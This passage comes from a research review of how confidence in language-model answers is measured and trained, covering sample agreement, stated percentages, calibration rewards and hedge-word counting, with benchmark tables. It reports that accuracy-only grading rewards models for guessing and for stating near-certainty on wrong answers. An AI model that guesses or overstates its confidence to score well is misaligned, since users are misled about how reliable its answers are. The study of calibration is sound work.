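| Actual agreement | 100 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Confidence estimated from a single answer can thus be about as well calibrated as confidence estimated from a hundred, at least on questions like those used for the correction, but it is much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Training the probe on five answers per question raised its AUROC to 0.708, still far below 0.836. For someone deciding which answers to withhold, most of the benefit of sampling comes from better ranking, which still requires sampling many answers per question.

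Zollo and colleagues had the same problem with transfer as Ma and colleagues. When they fitted the correction on one set of mathematical problems and applied it to the other, whole-sequence probability had an ECE of 0.140, worse than 0.101 without correction. The probe did slightly better, at 0.095, while actual agreement, which needs no fitting, stayed at 0.035.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

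Agreement measures how consistent a model's answers are, so it can't detect an error the model makes every time. If a model miscopies a digit on one run in ten, the other nine runs will outvote the error. But suppose it is asked how many posts a 100-metre fence needs with one every 10 metres, and it always divides 100 by 10 without adding the post at the end. All ten runs will answer 10 instead of 11, and its confidence will be 1. More samples would measure agreement more precisely without revealing the error. Methods that predict agreement have the same problem, as Zollo and colleagues acknowledge.

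In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer and whether other signals can detect these errors. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 randomly sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

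For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.46. The definition of semantic entropy nearly guarantees this result, because entropy is zero when all samples agree, and no right answer can score as more certain than that. The AUROC also fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for token probability and from 0.76 to 0.63 for P(True). These drops are more informative because the definitions of those scores don't guarantee them. An answer that a model repeats every time also tends to have high probability at each step, so the different scores tend to fail on the same questions.

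Using a second model helps somewhat in detecting self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a probe on another model's activations as it read the answer, and combined it with a probe on the original model. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, this raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. But the combined score does not come only from the model's own probabilities, and training the probes requires labelled answers.

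Tan and colleagues used trivia and science questions, where a model may have learned a common misconception from its training text. Errors in mathematics might vary more, since a calculation can go wrong in many ways. This fits the low ECE that Zollo and colleagues found for agreement on mathematics. Shared mistakes still occur in mathematics, however. In Mallappa's data, the majority answer from 16 traces was wrong on 27 of 300 GSM8K problems, although at least one trace reached the right answer on 21 of those. Some of the 27 may be among the flawed GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues found.

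## The view that models should state their confidence and can be trained to do it well

A user can also ask a model how sure it is. Anyone can read "80% confident", but collecting and combining token probabilities requires a program, and the companies that run the best-known models often don't release them. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) got no token probabilities from OpenAI's o3, none they could use from DeepSeek's models, and only the five most probable tokens at each position from GPT-4o. Stating a confidence adds only a few tokens to a single run, whereas measuring agreement takes several runs.

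Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, also argue that a token probability applies to a piece of text, whereas a stated percentage can express confidence in the claim itself, as a person does when saying that a vaccine will probably work. But the model predicts the percentage as text too, and ordinary training does nothing to make answers stated with 90% confidence correct nine times in ten. The case for this view therefore depends mostly on whether further training can make stated confidence match accuracy.

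### Early tests on arithmetic and fallacies

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, to state its confidence after each answer. They trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions paired with its own answers, right or wrong. The target confidence was the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right. This target is crude. It would be low even for 10 × 10 = 100, because GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers.

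Lin and colleagues then tested the model on two other sets of questions. Questions in the first set had several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3's typical accuracy was 65% on these and 21% on the training questions, so the model had to raise its confidence to stay calibrated. It did so only partly, but its Brier score of 0.220 was much better than that of the answer's token probability (0.374) or a constant confidence chosen on the training questions (0.341). On the second set, multiplication and division, the stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as a constant (0.153) and worse than token probability (0.104). They say that calibration generalized reasonably well to both sets, but the multiplication and division scores give little support for this.

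Newer models without such training were bad at stating their confidence on logic questions. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 250 questions on formal fallacies, which ask whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The models got between 62% and 70% right on these and on a second set about causes. Asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, both OpenAI models gave 100 to every answer about fallacies, which means an ECE of at least 0.30 and an AUROC of 0.5. Mistral gave 100 to 79% of its answers and 95 to the rest.

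### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, after publicly registering their analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but results differed greatly between tests. The table compares logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test.

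| Model | Logic: accuracy | Logic: confidence | Reading: accuracy | Reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 100% | 94% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 89% | 84% | 86% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the puzzles, where it was usually wrong, than on the reading questions, where it was nearly always right. Seven of the 11 models solved fewer than half of the puzzles, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 26 to 55 points. The other four solved at least 95%, and o3 was underconfident by 15 points. The prompt allowed only 100 words of reasoning in the reply, which probably hurt the models that did not first reason in a separate trace. The researchers removed every question that at least one model failed to answer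 in a usable form, which left only 86 puzzles, but the gaps are far too large to come from the small sample.

People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long known as the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier. Someone who always says 80% is overconfident by 40 points on a test where they get 40% right, and underconfident by 15 points on a test where they get 95% right. Whether a study finds that models are overconfident therefore depends partly on which tests the researchers chose.

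Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given age and sex would die, and to state their confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The ranges varied the difficulty without changing the topic. This is not a formal task, but life tables give the true probability. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Models sold as reasoning models adjusted their confidence much better, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and true probability, compared with 0.48 for the rest. Some of that advantage may come from memory, since about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed clear knowledge of the tables. The hard-easy effect (overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones) remained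 when the researchers excluded replies that showed such knowledge.

As this would predict, models have very large calibration errors on very hard tests. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, publishes results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics and other subjects. It calculates calibration error from stated confidence by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives its figures for February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 45.9% right with a calibration error of 50 points, Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.4% with 46 points, GPT-5 Pro got 31.6% with 49 points, and Amazon's Nova Pro got 4.4% with 80 points.

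Adding a model's accuracy to its calibration error gives an upper limit for its average confidence. For the eight models in that list, the limit is between 80% and 96%, although their accuracy ranges from 4% to 46%. One would expect this if confidence barely responded to difficulty. Mistakes in the answer key inflate the calibration errors somewhat. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, and the exam's organizers partly confirmed this.

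### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading trains models to guess, just as exams train students to guess. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns none, so declining never improves a model's expected score. Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 60 questions out of 100 and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If one declines those 40 and scores 60, the other can guess, score about 70 and rank higher, despite giving about 30 wrong answers.

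Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of grading, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to a program pass its tests, and the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute unwarranted guessing to both next-word prediction and evaluation by accuracy. They favor changing how the main benchmarks award points over adding special tests for false statements because, even with such tests, a developer who wants to top the main rankings will still train models to guess.

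The argument explains why models rarely decline to answer. It explains inflated confidence percentages less directly. Ordinary grading ignores stated confidence, so a model is not penalized for writing "100%" after a guess. The basic reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards ignores it too. Whether such training makes calibration worse is a separate question, discussed later.

### When an answer is worth giving

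Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a threshold t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. When t is 0.8, a mistake loses 4 points, so an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.5 points on average and one with a 70% chance loses 0.5. Multiplying every score by 1 − t gives the payoff used earlier to explain abstention. When t is 0, there is no penalty for mistakes, as in ordinary grading.

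Stating the threshold matters because a model that isn't told the penalty for wrong answers will answer too often when the penalty is harsh or too rarely when it is mild. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and declines otherwise. Testers can check this by comparing how often the model is right and wrong at several thresholds, without asking it to give its confidence as a percentage.

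### A reward that makes calibration pay

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the usual reward for a correct answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. If the model states confidence q, then

- a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q²
- a wrong answer earns 0 − q² = −q²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

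p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating p. The expected reward is then p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. The reward still favors accuracy, because an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.09.

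That last property is easy to lose. If training rewarded only calibration, a model could write nonsense, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues warn that some earlier methods carry this risk. Replacing the squared error with logarithmic loss would bring the risk back, even if the reward for correctness stayed in place. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while nonsense stated at 0% would score 0. The squared error avoids this because it cannot exceed 1, the reward for a right answer.

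Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same reward from the abstention rule. They first put a random threshold in each training prompt and graded the response by the rule at that threshold. The threshold had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model declined to answer too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then had the model always answer and state its confidence q, and counted it as declining at every threshold above q.

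To keep the rewards between −1 and 1, they gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining, where t is the confidence threshold. A model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average by answering, which is still better than declining only when p exceeds t. A model that states confidence q answers at thresholds below q and declines at those above, and its reward can be averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If its answer is right, the thresholds below q contribute q and those above contribute the integral of 2t − 1 from q to 1, which is q − q², for a total of 2q − q². If its answer is wrong, the thresholds below q contribute −q instead, and the total is −q². These are the two rewards used by Damani and colleagues, so a model trained with them is learning to answer or decline at every threshold at once.

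### Results on mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15,000 mathematical problems. The model wrote a solution, then an analysis of what might be wrong with it, then its confidence. The table gives averages over GSM8K and two other sets of mathematical problems.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
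| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Trained for correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| The same, judged by a second trained model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Trained for correctness and calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| The same, after a warm-up on examples | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

The model trained for correctness alone had an expected calibration error close to its error rate of 27%, as it would if it stated near-certainty every time. The calibration reward removed most of this calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. But without the warm-up, the stated confidence ranked answers less well than a second model trained to judge them. The warm-up, on 500 solutions with analyses of their weak points written by DeepSeek-R1, closed that gap. The second model also adds a lot of computation, because it is as large as the first and has to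 process every answer.

Training with the new reward reduced calibration error much more than prompting did. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, asking the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with the new reward lowered it to 0.03, or to 0.09 when the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis.

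Wu and colleagues trained a smaller and newer model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They measured calibration error with a version of ECE that smooths over neighboring confidence values instead of grouping them into bins. The "constant" column gives the Brier score a model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

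| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Constant | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as released | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.206 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for correctness only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.231 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.239 | 0.902 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.248 | 0.699 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.249 | 0.738 |
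| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.218 | 0.706 |

GPT-5 and the trained Qwen3-4B had similar calibration errors, but GPT-5's stated confidence was barely more useful than a constant 68% for every answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was much less useful than a constant. Qwen3-4B's confidence was far more informative about its own answers. On the 2024 and 2025 examinations themselves, its calibration errors were 0.032 and 0.077, and its AUROC was about 0.95 on both.

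Wu and colleagues conclude that small models can learn to identify their limits better than large ones. The comparison favors their model, though, because they trained it on mathematics for this purpose and only prompted the others. Many of the 100 problems are also far too hard for a weak model. Identifying such problems may be easier than detecting a mistake in one the model can usually solve, yet either ability can produce a high AUROC.

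They also tested an alternative to stated confidence. Their training method, PPO, uses a second network, called a critic, to predict the model's reward. When they took the critic's prediction at the end of the answer as the confidence, the calibration error on BeyondAIME was 0.061, about a third of the error for stated confidence. This method requires access to the critic, which users do not have.

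### Confidence in single steps

Wu and colleagues trained other versions of their model to state a confidence for each step of the final solution, because a single percentage at the end doesn't show where the solution may have gone wrong. The automatic check could only mark the final answer, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying them can be misleading, because ten steps at 80% each give 11% overall, which is sensible for a wrong solution, but no single step looks doubtful. If they take the lowest confidence instead, an overall 11% requires at least one step at 11%.

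The untrained model's step confidences had an AUROC of 0.617 when GPT-5 judged which steps were correct. Training that multiplied the step confidences raised this to 0.741, and training that took their minimum raised it to 0.788. So rewarding only the final answer can teach a model something about where its errors are.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model write a fixed marker of uncertainty whenever a step seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that contained the marker rose from 38% to 59%, which still left about four in ten unmarked.

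### A few favorite numbers

Models use only a few of the possible percentages when they state their confidence. On the life-expectancy questions of Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidences stated by ordinary chat models and 61% of those stated by reasoning models were multiples of five, compared with fewer than 1% of the token probabilities they collected. Rounding to the nearest five points has little effect on calibration. Giving nearly all answers a high confidence, as in the study by Dai and Wang described earlier, matters far more because right and wrong answers then get the same number.

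In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain why this is hard to fix with reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses per problem from three open models on mathematics, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. During reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the responses it writes, so one that almost never writes "40%" has little chance to learn when "40%" would have received a higher reward.

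The paper makes this exact. Let π be the probability that the model states a particular confidence value, u the expected reward for stating it, and J the average expected reward over all the values the model might state. The push that training gives towards that value is

π × (u − J)

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model can state only "95%" or "40%" as its confidence. Under the squared error, stating 40% earns a higher expected reward. But if the model states 40% only one time in a hundred, the training push towards that choice is about 25 times weaker than if the model states it half the time.

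Wang and colleagues observed this effect when they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues. ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't rise, because the model mostly moved probability between a few frequently used values. The hard-easy effect also persisted: accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, an easier set of mathematical problems, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Over eight mathematical test sets, however, the trained model's AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.72 before training.

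To fix this, the researchers teach the model to use a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They run it 50 times on each problem and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the solve rate and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the model solves a problem on 30 of the 50 runs, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. Across the 50 runs, these targets average 60%, the solve rate, so they are calibrated for the problem as a whole while still separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then select the same number of examples for each target value. They train the model on the target confidence for every selected response, but on the reasoning only for correct ones.

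With this preparation, the ECE of Damani and colleagues' method on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Both measures also improved for the four other training methods that Wang and colleagues tried. The clustering is therefore a real obstacle, but it depends at least partly on how training starts.

### Effects of the prompt's wording

How a question is asked can change a model's apparent confidence as much as the quality of its answer does. Pawitan and Holmes also measured confidence by asking models to reconsider and counting how often they kept their answers. On the questions about causes, Mistral kept only 13% of its answers after the prompt "Please think again carefully", but 98% when the researchers first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always ask models to double-check. GPT-4 Turbo stated a confidence of at least 95 for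 78% of its answers to the same questions, yet when asked for fair betting odds, it never gave better than even odds that it was right. Pawitan and Holmes suspect that the models interpreted "odds" in different ways, and conclude that the models have no coherent sense of confidence.

These statements came from 2024 models that had not been trained to state their confidence. But *DirEAG* (2026), a paper on stated confidence in mathematics, also notes that the stated values depend on whether the model is prompted for a confidence directly, for several candidate answers, or for reasoning first. It warns against treating a stated confidence as a calibrated probability by default.

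Training can make a model use one wording and scale consistently, but the choice of scale still matters. Wang and colleagues compared scales in models trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues. On mathematics, models that could say only "low", "medium" or "high" had an AUROC of 0.74, those using whole numbers from 0 to 9 had 0.79, and those using percentages had 0.82. Words are easier to read, but a scale of three words allows only a coarse ranking of answers.

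### New subjects

Training on mathematics also helps in other subjects, though much less than in mathematics itself. On five sets of other questions, Damani and colleagues' mathematics-trained model had an ECE of 0.25, which was far better than the 0.49 of the model trained only for correctness but far worse than its own 0.10 on mathematics. The version with the warm-up had an ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy on these questions fell below that of the untrained model. When a model they had trained on HotpotQA gave incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question on different runs, its confidences in those answers often added up to more than 100%.

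Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and describe calibration as a skill that transfers. The calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, and AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. But the model was still very overconfident. It answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.459 means that its stated confidence averaged roughly 50%.

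Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics and tested them on eight sets of mostly factual questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) for the five reinforcement learning methods ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 on these questions, compared with 0.12 to 0.28 on mathematics. With their preparation, it was between 0.17 and 0.19 for all five. Calibration error nearly disappears when the training questions resemble the test questions. Guo, Gu and colleagues used the same reward on factual questions and reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049.

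Two newer methods have the model state its confidence at more than one point. In *CALIBER* (2026), the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem before it reasons, and how likely its answer is to be right afterwards. The model was better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, possibly because the early estimate makes it judge the problem before committing to one approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds confidence stated during the reasoning to the squared-error reward.

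It is also unclear whether training a model to state its confidence works better than training a separate estimator. Damani and colleagues found that stated confidence carried over to new subjects better than separately trained estimators did, and Wu and colleagues' critic, though very accurate on mathematics, did worse than stated confidence on SimpleQA. But *When Words Fall Short* (2026) argues that researchers had trained such estimators for too long. The paper's own estimator, which uses the model's internal activations, was trained on HotpotQA. Its Brier score on other tasks was 0.184 early in training and worsened to 0.258 with more training. Such estimators can substantially outperform stated confidence trained by reinforcement learning if their training is stopped early enough.

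*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence correlated with accuracy at only 0.04 before fine-tuning, while its estimates after fine-tuning correlated at 0.73. However, the later estimates were read with a probe, so the improvement doesn't show that the model could have put them into words.

Stating confidence as an easily read percentage also has risks. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise number too much even when such numbers are well calibrated on average. It also warns that if a model hasn't been trained to state its confidence, its percentage may be a learned way of talking that doesn't reflect any internal uncertainty. Someone who reads "95%" under a proof can't tell whether the model learned to state confidence on proofs, on school arithmetic or not at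 all.

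## The view that doubt shows in the wording

On this view, unprompted words of doubt in a model's working, such as "maybe" or "wait, that can't be right", show how likely its answer is to be wrong. A model may write them even if it has never learned to state its confidence as a percentage. Counting them requires a single run and no token probabilities, so anyone who can read the model's text can do it.

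Hedging in a model's reasoning trace can be used to rank right answers above wrong ones about as well as its stated confidence can, but hedging in the final answer is barely useful for this.

The fence problem shows why a hedge in a trace is hard to interpret. One trace might read "100 / 10 = 10, so the fence needs 10 posts", which is wrong but contains no hedge. Another might continue, "Maybe I should count the post at the start. Let me check with 20 metres: posts at 0, 10 and 20, so three", and reach the right answer, 11, because the hedge led to a check that found the mistake.

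### Counting hedges

The simplest way to detect doubt in wording is to search for words from a fixed list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a study of moral questions, uses a short list that includes "might", "perhaps" and "unclear". Its program matches only whole words, so "may" doesn't match inside "maybe", and it skips a word if a negation such as "not" appears in the three tokens before it.

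A fixed list of hedge words can miss common hedges and count words that express no doubt. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, used a long list that includes "would", "should" and "almost" but lacks "maybe". In mathematics, "almost all integers" has an exact meaning, and "this would give x = 3" may just report a calculation.

A language model can do the counting instead. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prompts a model to extract every expression of uncertainty from a sentence. This catches expressions missing from a word list, but it needs an extra model call for each sentence.

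The same word can also mean different things in different models. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines the confidence of a word as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. Figures from Vanhoyweghen and colleagues allow a similar calculation for words in traces on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 mathematics problems of varying difficulty. When "guess" appeared in a trace, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 30% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 55%, although their overall accuracy was similar, at 72.5% and 69.1%. This difference is a good reason to build a separate word list for each model.

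### SELFDOUBT

In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) built lists of hedging and checking words without an answer key. They asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that a speaker uses when uncertain and 50 that a speaker uses when testing an answer. They kept the words that appeared in at least three of a model's five replies, for at least three of the four models. They then used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors that lie close together when meanings are similar, to pick the ten most typical words of each kind. The hedges include "possibly", "maybe" and "likely", and the checking words include "recheck", "verifying" and "prove".

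These words are the seeds for finding each model's own phrases. The method takes 90 of the model's traces and collects every phrase of one to three words found in at least nine of them. It then measures whether each phrase is closer to the average of the hedges or to the average of the checking words. If a phrase is clearly closer to one average, the method adds it to the corresponding list. Otherwise, it discards the phrase. Pandey and colleagues set the threshold for "clearly" separately for each model after looking at how the phrases scored.

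With h as the number of hedges in a trace and v as the number of checking phrases, the score is

hedge-to-verify ratio = h / (v + 1)

A higher ratio means more doubt. Adding 1 avoids division by zero when a trace has no checks. Take three short traces:

- 6 hedges and 2 checks give 6 / 3 = 2.
- 6 hedges and 5 checks give 6 / 6 = 1.
- No hedges give 0, however many checks there are.

The extra checks halve the second trace's score. But the formula is crude, because a trace with one "maybe" and no checks also scores 1, and "let me check" counts as a check even if none follows.

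The full SELFDOUBT score combines the ratio with the model's stated confidence. To put the two on the same scale, it subtracts the average from each and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model's ratios average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its stated confidences average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points. For an answer with a ratio of 2 and 95% confidence, the ratio is two standard deviations above average, which lowers the score by 2, and the confidence is one above, which raises it by 1, so the score is −1. With a ratio of 1 and the same confidence, the score would be +1.

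Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on questions from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (many subjects, with ten options per question) and BIG-Bench Hard (27 kinds of reasoning task). Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B gave full reasoning traces. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave only summaries, written by the provider's system. The table shows the average AUROC over the 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

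| Score | Runs per question | All | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio and stated confidence (SELFDOUBT) | 1 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Ratio alone | 1 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence alone | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Trace length alone | 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

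SELFDOUBT beat semantic entropy in 17 of the 21 combinations with about a tenth of the compute. Its lead over trace length combined with stated confidence is much less secure. It won 12 combinations and lost 9, which could easily happen by chance. It won 9 of the 12 combinations with full traces but only 3 of the 9 with summaries.

### Traces with no hedges at all

The absence of hedges in a trace is strong evidence that its answer is right, but a hedge is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Of the 5,455 traces in the study, 25.4% had no hedges, and 96.1% of those reached the right answer. Accuracy over all the traces was about 80.5%, which implies about 75% for those with at least one hedge. It also implies that about 95% of the traces with wrong answers contained a hedge, as did about 70% of those with right answers.

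Pandey and colleagues built a rule for withholding answers on this basis. It accepts every answer whose trace has no hedges, and accepts the others only if their SELFDOUBT score is above average. The rule accepted answers to 70.7% of the questions, and 89.7% of those answers were correct.

One of the researchers rechecked the 54 unhedged answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong. In 30 cases the answer key or the grading was at fault, for example where the grading program required "False" and the model had written "false". Another 16 questions were ambiguous. That left 8 real errors in 1,384 answers, or 0.6%. If the ambiguous cases also count as errors, the rate is 1.7%. The recheck covered only answers marked wrong, so it would have missed any wrong answers that the benchmarks had marked correct.

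The method failed on Gemini. Only 7 of its 775 traces had no hedges, and 4 of those 7 answers were right. On BIG-Bench Hard, SELFDOUBT had an AUROC of 0.64 for Gemini, compared with 0.83 for trace length alone. Pandey and colleagues attribute the failure to the sparse wording of Gemini's summaries. But sparse wording should produce more traces without hedges, as it did for Claude and Grok, where about half had none. Gemini's threshold for accepting a phrase as a hedge was the loosest of the seven, so its list may have included phrases that occur in almost every summary.

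The ratio depends heavily on such choices. With only the seed words, its AUROC for Claude on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.83 to 0.70. When Pandey and colleagues made all the thresholds up to 50% looser or stricter, the ratio's average AUROC varied by 0.126, but the combined score's varied by only 0.025 because stated confidence made up for poor lists.

Only part of this evidence concerns formal tasks. BIG-Bench Hard includes arithmetic, true-or-false expressions, formal fallacies and closing brackets, but also film recommendations and sarcasm. Pandey and colleagues describe all three benchmarks as multiple choice, although their prompts for a few tasks ask for a number or a string of brackets. The ratio's AUROC averaged 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.79 on MMLU-Pro. Three of the eight real errors without hedges were bracket sequences with one bracket too many, which a short program would have detected.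 The researchers did not test programming or long mathematical solutions.

They also warn that a model or prompt that discourages hedging could distort the score. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses prompts that tell a model to hedge any reasoning step that feels uncertain, or to mention when it changes its mind. A list and threshold fitted to a model's usual style might not work with such prompts. A hedge can also come after the answer has stopped changing, a problem discussed later.

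### Wording on mathematics problems

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues provide a more direct test on mathematics, using Omni-MATH and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They measured the share of sentences in each trace containing a hedge from their fixed list. The median was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on the much harder exam. Within each benchmark, traces with more hedging were slightly less likely to be correct. On Omni-MATH the correlation was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on the exam it was −0.10 and −0.04. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness.

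They did better by using the data to choose the words. For each common word, they compared the accuracy of answers whose traces contained it with average accuracy. The words associated with the lowest accuracy included "complexity", "guess", "stuck" and "hard", but no word reliably signaled a right answer. They then tried a rule that predicts a wrong answer whenever any of the five words with the lowest accuracy appears. The rule's Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on the exam, compared with 0.065 and 0.085 for a threshold on stated confidence.

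Some of these words may indicate the topic more than doubt. The list of 25 harmful words also contains "positions", "combination", "constraints" and "four", which are common in counting problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 58% of the discrete mathematics problems in Omni-MATH and 78% of the algebra problems. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues note that words of uncertainty may just be more common on harder problems. Such words can help someone decide which questions to send to a better model, but they are less useful for catching an error on a problem the model usually solves.

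In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) counted expressions of confidence as well as doubt. They tested four open reasoning models on about 120 problems from mathematics competitions. For each model, they selected the phrases whose counts best predicted whether its answers were right, then sorted them into confident ones, such as "exactly" and "no mistake", and uncertain ones, such as "wait" and "not 100% sure". Unlike SELFDOUBT, this method needs problems with known answers.

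When uncertain phrases outnumbered confident ones near the end of a trace, the answer was wrong every time, for all four models. When confident phrases were more common, between 80% and 98% of the answers were right. However, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the wrong answers to traces that reached the length limit. A model that is stuck is much easier to recognize than one that has finished a fluent but mistaken solution.

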